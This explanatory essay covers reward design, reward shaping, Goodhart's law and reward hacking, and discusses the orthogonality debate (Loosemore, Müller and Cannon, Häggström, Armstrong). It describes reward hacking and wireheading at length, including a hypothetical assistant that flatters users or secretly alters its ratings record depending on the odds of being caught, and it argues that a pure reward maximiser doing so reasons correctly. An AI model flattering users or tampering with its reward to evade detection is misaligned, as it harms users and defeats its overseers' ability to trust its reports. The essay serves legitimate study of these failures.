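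In Sorg's thesis, the best reward sometimes reverses the designer's preferences. A learner can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1.0 each. Worms are easy to find and eat. To catch a fish, the learner has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. A learner that lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best internal reward strongly favors worms and strongly penalizes fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favors fish and heavily penalizes eating the bait. With rewards that kept the designer's order of preference, fishing was worthwhile only for lifetimes of about 40,000 steps or more.

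The best reward may also change as the learner improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) works through an example in which the learner starts by choosing actions at random. The designer first penalises only the worst action and rewards all the others equally. Once the learner has dropped that action, the designer also penalises the second worst, and so on. This requires her to know which actions are worst, which is difficult in a large task.

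### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and even in a tiny problem it can make the best policy fail at the task. Suppose a robot can stand on a far square or on a near square next to a bin. Stepping from the near square to the bin earns 3 and ends the run. With a discount rate of 0.9, walking straight from the far square to the bin returns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. To encourage the robot, the designer adds a bonus of 0.9 for every move from the far square to the near one. Walking straight to the bin now returns 0.9 + 2.7 = 3.6. But moving back and forth between the two squares forever earns the bonus on every second step and returns 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so the best policy never reaches the bin.

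In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, giving it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. Sorg recounts that it rode in circles until they also punished it for travelling in the wrong direction.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which gives a number to every state, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$

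$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the near square have a potential of 1 and the far square and the bin a potential of 0. Moving from far to near still earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The bonuses for the round trip now add up to zero. The step from the near square to the bin also has a bonus of −1, so the return for walking straight from the far square to the bin is 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, the same as without any bonus.

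This works for any potential function with bounded values, provided it is 0 wherever a run ends. When the learner adds up its discounted bonuses, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the first term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total added reward depends on where the learner starts, not on what it does afterwards, so it can't make one policy better than another. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They describe how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals.

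The guarantee also limits how much shaping of this kind can do. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved that a Q-learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its estimates. So shaping gives the learner a better first guess, which experience gradually overwrites. This can save a great deal of time, but it would not help the bird with the faulty memory, as Singh and colleagues explain. That bird needs a permanent reason to keep exploring, and a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot provide one, so a designer who wants that kind of help has to give up the guarantee.

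### When a means becomes an end

Without the guarantee, a very small bonus can do enormous damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with an example of three states. The learner starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$, so the learner usually stays there for a long time. It then reaches the instrumental goal, which is only a means and has a reward of −1. From there it can stay, receiving −1 at every step, or move on to the terminal goal, which is what the designer wants. The terminal goal earns a large reward $M$ and sends the learner back to the common state.

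Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01 and $M$ be 100. A learner that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1, a twentieth of the reward for the end, to mark it as progress. A full cycle now earns 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but a learner that stays at the means earns 5 per step. So it stays there forever, one move away from what the designer wants. By her own standard it earns −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world. The same happens with any reward for the means above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for the end.

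Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing up reward with value. A state next to a large payoff has a high value, even if being there is unpleasant in itself. They model a faulty reward function as a blend,

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the designer's true reward, $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture. With the numbers above, the learner gets stuck once $\beta$ passes about 2%. They prove that in this example any fixed share, however small, leads to the worst outcome if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. According to Marklund and colleagues, an $\epsilon$ below $\beta/3$ and an $M$ above $9/\beta^2$ will do. For a share of 10%, that means an $\epsilon$ below about 0.033 and an $M$ above 900.

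The danger arises when the learner can't often return to the states the designer values for their own sake, but can easily return to, or stay in, states that are valuable only for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute and gradually increases the time. A cure ends the treatment, so the therapist can earn no further reward. If the reward function gives credit for each short success, the therapist earns the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

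Learning a reward model from comparisons can produce this mistake even if the designer writes no bonus by hand. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. Shown two short clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure, most people would prefer the one where it gets closer. The usual method assumes that people choose only by the rewards within each clip, so the fitted model rewards getting closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves from the same state and judge them by their prospects, then with enough data the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant.

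An actual case occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key. A program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This failure is far milder than the therapist example, and the theorem about small shares covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also say that their exact formula for the blend is probably too strict to hold in real systems. Still, the ladder has both dangerous features, since the program could stay on the top rung indefinitely but could finish the level only once. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to model people's choices as depending on both the rewards within a clip and the value of the place where it ends, and to learn the two separately. The separation would have to be very accurate, because even a small share of value is enough to spoil the three-state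 example.

### How experts choose rewards

In the experiments with the bird and the thirsty animal, a computer tested every candidate reward against the designer's own score, but engineers usually tune rewards by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

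Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. All had research experience or substantial training in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a version of the hungry-thirsty world. They knew the true score was the number of steps without hunger, and the ten best entries earned a $10 bonus. Although any of the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, 97% of the participants added something to it.

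The researchers then computed a near-perfect policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy for the true score. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, even though the world was tiny and each reward function consisted of just four numbers.

At some point, 83% of the participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match, while only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best and gave it 1, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. Each number looks sensible alone, but together they make standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy, because quenching thirst while hungry raises the reward by 1.3 and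 a meal raises it by only another 0.7. In the best function from 2009, quenching thirst raised the reward by 0.04 and a meal raised it by another 0.51.

In the standard textbook, Barto and Sutton advise designers to use reward to convey what they want, not how to get it. Booth and colleagues point out that Barto and Sutton depart from this advice when they give a learner called Dyna-Q+ a bonus that grows with the time since it last tried an action, much like the bird's reward for novelty. Such bonuses can work, as the bird example showed, but they suit a particular learner.

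To test how much a reward function's success depends on the learner, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score each produced. When they changed the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical order). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They call a reward function overfit when it does well with one learner at the expense of others, and they found signs of this among the experts' reward functions too. Of 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and abandoned one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test for overfitting, because doing much worse with a single algorithm is enough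 to count. The correlations are stronger evidence, although they come from one toy world.

This dependence on the learner is expected in the optimal reward problem, where the best internal reward compensates for a specific learner's weaknesses. But it means that an engineer who upgrades the learner may have to redesign the reward too. A weak learner may do well on a flawed reward function only because it never discovers that drinking for ever yields more reward. Booth and colleagues found the flaws by computing near-perfect policies, and a more capable learner would find them too.

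## Is a learner that ignores the designer's goal making a mistake?

The can-collecting robot that ran its battery flat so that the staff would carry it home had found the best policy for its reward function. So has a simulated animal that stands at the water and drinks forever, if its designer chose the four numbers badly. Both look stupid to anyone who knows what the designer wanted, but we can also judge them by what they were trying to get. Philosophers and economists call this standard instrumental rationality, which means choosing the means that best serve one's own goals, given one's beliefs. The standard doesn't assess the goals themselves, so a burglar who brings the right tools is more rational than one who forgets them.

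### The argument in steps

1. An agent reasons well about what to do if it chooses the action that best serves its own goals, given its beliefs.
2. This agent has one goal, which is to receive as much reward as possible.
3. So it reasons well if it chooses the action with the highest expected reward.
4. The designer's goal bears on that choice only where it affects the expected reward.
5. So if the action with the highest expected reward defeats the designer's goal, an agent that takes it has made no error of reasoning.

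The conclusion depends on a definition of good reasoning that some philosophers find too narrow. It also assumes that the agent wants only reward, which is stipulated for Bob but may not be true of trained systems.

For agents that do fit the assumption, the conclusion can seem obvious. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis built around a software demonstration of idealised learners, Aslanides (2016) calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for a learner that wants to maximise reward. In one demonstration, a learner searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later observation comes with the largest reward the program can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. The learner plans six steps ahead, and at first it explores the maze as usual. Once the altering tile is within six steps, the learner abandons the search and goes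 straight there. Every action then gives the same reward, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. The planner was working normally and found the altering tile in the same way as it would have found the dispenser.

### Helping, flattering or altering the record

In an invented example, Alice's assistant program now collects ratings from 0 to 10 and has three options in one conversation. It can help the user, which involves giving some unwelcome advice. It can flatter the user. Or it can ignore the user and change the stored rating to 10. If Alice notices the change, she enters a 0.

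| Action | User's happiness | Rating (the reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 8 | 7 |
| Flatter | 3 | 9 |
| Alter the record | 0 | 10, or 0 if Alice notices |

Alice would choose helping. A reward maximiser with these options never would, because flattery is certain to earn more. Whether it flatters or alters the record depends on the probability $p$ that Alice will notice. Altering the record has an expected reward of

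$$10(1-p) + 0 \cdot p = 10(1-p)$$

which is more than 9 only if $p$ is below 10%. If the agent puts the chance at 5%, altering the record is worth 9.5 and is the rational choice. At 20% it is worth 8, and the agent should flatter.

The happiness column does not affect the agent's choice, which would be the same if the user's happiness after an altered record were −1,000 instead of 0. Alice's wishes affect the calculation only through the chance that she notices and the 0 she then enters.

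The agent can still make mistakes. If it believes that $p$ is 20% and alters the record anyway, it gives up a point of expected reward. If it puts $p$ at 5% when the evidence points to 40%, it misjudges the value of altering the record, which is only 6. Flattering out of habit when $p$ is 5% would also be a mistake, but such a mistake can be better for Alice, because the user would end up happier than with an altered record.

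Alice can change what the agent does without improving its reasoning. Suppose she enters −20 instead of 0 when she catches the agent altering the record. Altering it is then worth $10 - 30p$, which beats flattery only if $p$ is below about 3.3%. But the larger penalty only makes the agent more likely to flatter. To get it to help, she also has to make flattery worth less than 7, the value of helping. If she entered 0 whenever she detected flattery, she would have to detect it more than about 22% of the time. If she kept the original entry of 0 for altering the record, she would have to catch that more than 30% of the time. If she managed both, the agent would help, but only because helping had the highest expected reward.

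Tomasik (2014), in an essay on wireheading, imagines two agents that consider rewriting their own code so that it always reports the maximum reward. One wants the reported reward to be as high as possible and concludes that rewriting the code is the quickest and surest way to achieve this. The other wants certain things to happen in the outside world. It predicts that it would stop working towards them after the rewrite, so it refuses and takes care not to make the change by accident. The agents choose differently because they want different things, even though both may predict the consequences equally well.

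### Defective without being irrational

Suppose a clockmaker fits a pendulum that is slightly too long, and the clock loses ten minutes a day. The clock is defective because it fails to do what its maker built it for, but it hasn't reasoned badly, since it doesn't reason. Alice's assistant does reason, so it is easier to blame its reasoning for what is really a fault in the goal she gave it. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes and attacks a passage in which Yudkowsky describes this kind of failure. A technical failure, Yudkowsky writes, occurs when the code doesn't do what the programmer thinks it does, "though it faithfully executes as you programmed it". In such a case, the programmer has made the mistake.

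The simulated bird that was rewarded only for eating worms did terribly by both its own standard and the designer's because its model was faulty. A better memory would have helped it on both counts. But better memory and planning would not bring the assistant closer to Alice's goal, and might only make it better at altering records without getting caught.

Some definitions of wireheading blur this distinction. Under one from 2012, an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its "true" utility, measured against the real world, and a substitute it calculates from its own model of the world. This fits many human cases. A heroin addict may also want to keep a job and be a good parent, but satisfies the craving at the expense of those wants, so the satisfaction is partly false by the addict's own standards.

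The definition is harder to apply to the assistant. If its true utility is reward, a successfully altered record yields a real 10, and there is no gap to exploit. If its true utility is the user's happiness, we have to explain why that is the assistant's utility and not just Alice's, since the assistant never aims at happiness. Unlike an addict, who has competing wants, the assistant consistently pursues a single goal and falls short only of its programmer's ideals. Yudkowsky made much the same point to Hibbard when he wrote that the AI is the code.

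A reward maximiser can still wirehead by its own standard. Suppose the assistant changed a screen that displays the rating but left the stored rating, which determines its reward, at 0. If it then mistook the number on the screen for its reward, it would miss out on the reward it is trying to maximise.

### Would an intelligent system notice the bug?

Loosemore thinks this way of talking underestimates machines. He criticises, for example, a scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky belongs to. A superintelligent machine is told to maximise human happiness, and it finds that the easiest way is to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that if a person proposed this, most of us would question their sanity. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

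Loosemore mainly argues that a capable machine would know it is fallible. It would know that its abstract concepts fit the world only loosely, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short for lack of resources. So it would know that its reasoning could lead it to an absurd conclusion. According to Loosemore, the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care" when the programmers tell it that the plan with the jars conflicts with their intentions and must be the result of a design error. He calls the assumption behind this answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and argues that no coherent system could accept it while knowing its own limits. He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

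Loosemore is right if the machine's goal is human happiness in the ordinary sense of the word. Putting people in jars would then be a mistake by the machine's own standard, and it would be irrational for the machine to ignore the programmers' protest, which is strong evidence of that mistake.

A reward maximiser has a different goal, so the protest affects it differently. Knowing that it is fallible gives Alice's assistant good reason to doubt its plan to alter the ratings record. For example, she may keep a backup, and the chance of getting caught may be 15% rather than 5%, in which case the assistant should flatter her instead. But these doubts are about whether altering the record will bring in the reward. If Alice explains that she meant the ratings to measure happiness, the assistant can agree with her without adopting her intention as its goal. It could truthfully say "I don't care"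 without implying that it thinks itself infallible.

People often sum up this reply as "the genie knows but doesn't care". *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* gives the example of a machine instructed to eradicate cancer. The machine could kill every living thing that might develop cancer, fully understanding that nobody wanted that, because the instruction didn't require a method people would like.

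An obvious remedy is to make the machine check its plans against what the programmers meant. Loosemore suggests checking code for this, and notes that Yudkowsky himself had called the idea extremely good. Yudkowsky's worry was that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might satisfy them most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before it acts would rewire them first. Rewiring them may score highest if the machine is designed to maximise their approval, but it breaks the rules if the machine must first get the consent of programmers it hasn't tampered with. Loosemore is entitled to assume the second design, but somebody has to write it correctly. The machine can't help with that, because the programmers have to choose its goals before it is intelligent enough to advise them.

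Developers first train present-day language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models have to learn early what words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that a system can understand such concepts without being motivated by them, but suggests that having them so early may matter. This is plausible, since later training can attach a motive to a concept only if the system has the concept. Learning these concepts early may therefore affect which goals a system is likely to acquire, but a system that did end up wanting only reward would still be reasoning correctly when it pursued reward.

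Loosemore also argues that intelligent reward maximisers will never exist. In a later essay, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, he responds to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had written that a learner good enough to seize its own reward sensor would have found "a formally correct solution to the reinforcement learning problem", though probably not the behaviour anyone wanted. Loosemore doesn't dispute the logic, but argues that reinforcement learning needs exponentially more computing power as tasks get harder. By his reckoning, controlling a model helicopter takes a PC, an artificial rat would take more than all the processing power on the planet, and cooking a meal would take all the computers in the local galactic cluster.

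AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, which contradicts Loosemore's forecast that the best such systems would only reach about the level of an insect. He pictured the learner as a laboratory rat that has to stumble on each behaviour before a reward can strengthen it. Modern learners generalise from what they have already tried, so they don't need to try everything. But a system that has learned from reward doesn't necessarily want reward, and AlphaProof's success doesn't settle whether it does.

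### Can a goal be irrational in itself?

Some philosophers reject the argument's definition of good reasoning. They think an agent can choose its means perfectly and still be irrational because of what it wants. Derek Parfit's example is a man who cares about his future pains as much as anyone, except for pains on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one to suffer it. Parfit thought this preference irrational because falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about a pain.

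Many people share Parfit's reaction. Yet the man may be extremely good at getting what he wants, and may book all his dental work for Tuesdays. He chooses his means well, even if something else is wrong with him. A philosopher who agrees with Parfit could say the same of Alice's assistant, which treats a number in a database as the only thing that matters and ignores the user's misery, which everyone has a reason to care about. On this view the assistant is irrational in a sense that the five steps leave out, though this doesn't make it any worse at altering the record.

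In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make the stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be able to question its goals and might revise them. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. The adult may also stop playing to attend to something more important.

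Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved Go program. People who worry about AI suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They argue that if it can think about everything else relevant to its situation, it is arbitrary to suppose that it can't think about that.

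In reply, Häggström (2021) agrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could consider whether another goal is better than its own. But it needs a criterion to decide, and the only one it has is its current goal. Suppose Alice's assistant considers whether to start caring about happiness instead of reward. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, it can expect a reward of 9.5 if it keeps its goal, and 7 if it switches and helps the user. It compares these options by reward, so it keeps its goal.

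The same reasoning can occasionally favour switching goals. Häggström describes a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which is captured by a more powerful machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. The captor offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the captive adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive accepts, because that leads to more paperclips. Similarly, the assistant would adopt Alice's goal if she could credibly promise to record a 10 for every conversation from then on.

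Müller and Cannon say there are thoughts that the Go program supposedly can't reach, including that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that whether this is true depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false, and an intelligent program would reject it as it would any other false statement. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program can accept that the statement is true without changing what it does, because it never had the goal of reducing suffering.

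The adult who lets a child win at chess doesn't really count against this, because the adult does so out of an existing desire for the child to be happy. Müller and Cannon themselves note that people often reflect on their goals when one conflicts with another. A reward maximiser, by assumption, has only one goal, so it can't face such a conflict.

Häggström thinks his reply could fail if three conditions hold. Moral realism would have to be true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Häggström is sceptical that all three hold but doesn't rule this out. If they do, his reply is partly circular, as he admits, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of any kind. Kant held that greater rationality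 brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon doubt that an agent could have the insight without the motive, but they don't show that it is impossible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "orthogonality thesis" in 2012 for the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He says that the thesis is false taken literally, since an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. He claims that highly intelligent agents with almost any other goal can exist.

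Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a theoretical learner with unlimited computing power that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. Any measurable goal has a matching reward signal, which AIXI would pursue with great skill. No one can build AIXI, because it is incomputable, but one can imagine asking an AIXI-like agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. If the design succeeds, such a machine is possible, whoever builds it.

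To deny this, Armstrong argues, one has to believe that there is some goal no effective agent could ever have. Then even a whole society with vast resources and a million years would fail to build such an agent, and no pattern of rewards could train one. It would also be impossible to build an oracle, a machine that accurately predicts the results of different actions, because anyone who had one could connect it to a system of ordinary human ability with the supposedly impossible goal. The system could then use the oracle's predictions to pick the action that best served its goal. If Alice's assistant, for example, can predict how a user will respond to flattery, it can use the prediction to raise the rating or to protect the user's happiness. It would be strange if it lost the ability to predict whenever its goal changed.

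None of this refutes Parfit, because Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency in achieving goals. Someone who thinks some aims are irrational in themselves can accept all of Armstrong's examples and call the agents in them efficient but irrational. So the disagreement is partly about what "rational" means. The practical question for Alice is whether a more capable system would drop a bad goal on its own, and Armstrong gives good reasons not to count on it.

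*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects instead that people use arguments that such agents are possible as if they showed that hostile AI is likely. This is a fair criticism of some arguments about risk. But the argument from instrumental rationality requires only that such agents are possible, because it is about what would count as a mistake for a reward maximiser if one existed.

### Contraception and the experience machine

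People who make this argument often compare the learner to a person who uses contraception. Natural selection gave us a desire for sex because sex led to reproduction. Many people understand this but still satisfy the desire while preventing reproduction, and they don't think the desire's origin obliges them to have children. Tomasik describes humans as "in rebellion" against the goals that their genes "intended" (the quotation marks around "intended" are his).

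The comparison with contraception shows that an agent can know what shaped its desires, and for what purpose, and disregard that purpose without making a mistake. But the two cases differ in two ways. Unlike genes, Alice has intentions, and she can object, inspect the record and change the reward function. Also, people who use contraception are not maximising a reward signal. They may want closeness with a partner, time for work, or a good life for the children they already have, so the comparison gives no reason to think that trained systems want reward.

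The other common parallel seems to point the opposite way. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person a perfectly pleasant simulated life. Many people say they would refuse to connect to it. If intelligent beings turn down perfect pleasure because it isn't real, one might expect an intelligent machine to turn down a fake reward.

Tomasik explains the refusal by what people care about. He models a parent's goals as a weighted sum, in which the parent's own happiness counts in full and each child's counts for half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent's happiness is 6 and that of each of two children is 8. The total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. In the machine, the parent's happiness would rise to 10, but the children would lose a parent and fall to 2 each, for a total of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the parent refuses. The parent has to decide beforehand, with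 true beliefs about what would happen to the children, even though once inside the parent might believe that they were perfectly happy and put the total at 20.

An agent whose goal contained only the first term would compare 10 with 6 and enter the machine. The parent is rational to refuse because the parent wants something the machine can't provide, whereas the assistant wants only the rating. (Some people may also refuse because they are attached to the life they already have, which would make their refusals weaker evidence that people value reality for its own sake.) The parallel therefore fails as an objection to the argument about reward maximisers, but it shows that an intelligent agent can have goals that a false signal would not satisfy.

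## How far can the reward rise while the goal suffers?

Suppose Alice locks the ratings database so that her assistant can't alter the record. The reward module now works exactly as she built it. But flattery still earns 9 and helping only 7, so the assistant flatters, and the user's happiness is 3 instead of 8. Alice might accept that loss, but a more capable assistant would find other ways to raise the rating, and nothing in her design limits how far they could lower the user's happiness.

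### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made a remark about monetary policy that later writers generalized: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a case from a traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards average speed. This is a sensible proxy when people drive as they usually do, because higher speeds then go with shorter journeys. But the learner learned to block the on-ramps with its cars. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely and the average speed rose, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving by the designer's measure, total journey time.

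Speed and journey time were correlated in ordinary driving, where drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely. The learner left those conditions as it searched for the highest speed, so the correlation no longer held.

A proxy can also fail without any new behaviour, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$. They represent optimisation as keeping only the outcomes with $M$ above a threshold, then raising that threshold. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, both contribute to an extreme score. When the goal's variance is four times the error's, the goal accounts for 80% of an extreme score on average, so it keeps rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation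 between goal and proxy falls towards zero among the remaining outcomes.

Rare but enormous errors are worse. Suppose the quality of an assistant's answers averages 1 and almost never exceeds 10, but a quirk in the scoring adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. Almost every answer that scores above 50 does so because of the quirk, so the top-scoring answers are no better on average than answers picked at random. If the quirk favours bad answers, selecting for high scores gives worse answers than picking at random. In an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, the largest errors occur where the goal's value is lowest. For one choice of their parameters, outcomes that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001, against 1 for all outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression from useless to harmful optimisation as the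 extreme values of the error grow relative to those of the goal. Alice can't easily tell which case she is in, because she would have to measure the goal as well as the proxy.

### Hackable pairs

Alice might hope to find a proxy that is safe however hard the learner pushes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a proxy would have to be like. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the designer's true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

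$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

So a learner could raise its proxy reward by switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ and leave the designer worse off. The pair of reward functions is unhackable if no switch between policies raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward function assigns a number to each room, and the robot's return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans.

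| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes. The attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and 1 in truth. The other two rooms score 0 and 2. |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes. The attic and bedroom score 2 on the proxy and 2.5 in truth. The kitchen alone scores 1 and 3. |

As long as the robot never acts at random, the designer can apparently leave out the kitchen, though not the bedroom as well, and can ignore small differences between rooms but not large ones. If the robot may act at random, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen fails. Cleaning the kitchen every day has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Tossing a coin each day and cleaning the attic on heads averages 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks the coin-tossing policy higher, although it gets half as much done.

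Skalse and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose among actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless as a reward.

The reason is that return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. It is the sum of these visit counts (with later visits counted for less), each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A policy is therefore a point in a space with one coordinate for each visit count, and all the points with the same return under a given reward function lie on a flat surface. If two reward functions rank policies differently, their surfaces tilt differently, and where they cross there is a wedge of directions in which one return rises and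 the other falls. (If one function is the exact reverse of the other, every improvement on one is a loss on the other.) Stochastic policies fill a solid region, because a learner can change its probabilities by any small amount, so there is always some policy from which it can step into the wedge. The robot's eight fixed cleaning plans are isolated points, and the steps between them may all miss the wedge.

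It doesn't help to consider only policies that are close to optimal on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because those sets are also solid regions. But for any finite set of policies with different visit counts, some useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that it will occur in training or that the loss will be large. It also covers harmless pairs of policies. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would benefit everyone but earn the robot little reward for dishes. That possibility alone makes its reward function hackable, though the robot is very unlikely to come across it in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason, and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite training experiments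 by Pan and co-authors, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some such experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then collapsed.

### How much optimisation is safe?

Almost every proxy is hackable, so a more useful question is how far a learner can optimise one before the harm outweighs the benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. They require only that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

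They proved a lower limit on how the true reward changes, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, have since tightened it:

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\geq\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation and $g$ is the gain on the proxy. Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and $1/f - 1$ if the new policy keeps only a fraction $f$ of what the base policy did, in the same proportions.

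Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. The learner keeps only the best-scoring part of the base policy's behaviour.

| Part kept | $\chi^2$ | Gain on the proxy | Guaranteed change in true reward | Change if both rewards follow bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Best tenth | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Best hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −3.62 | 2.13 |

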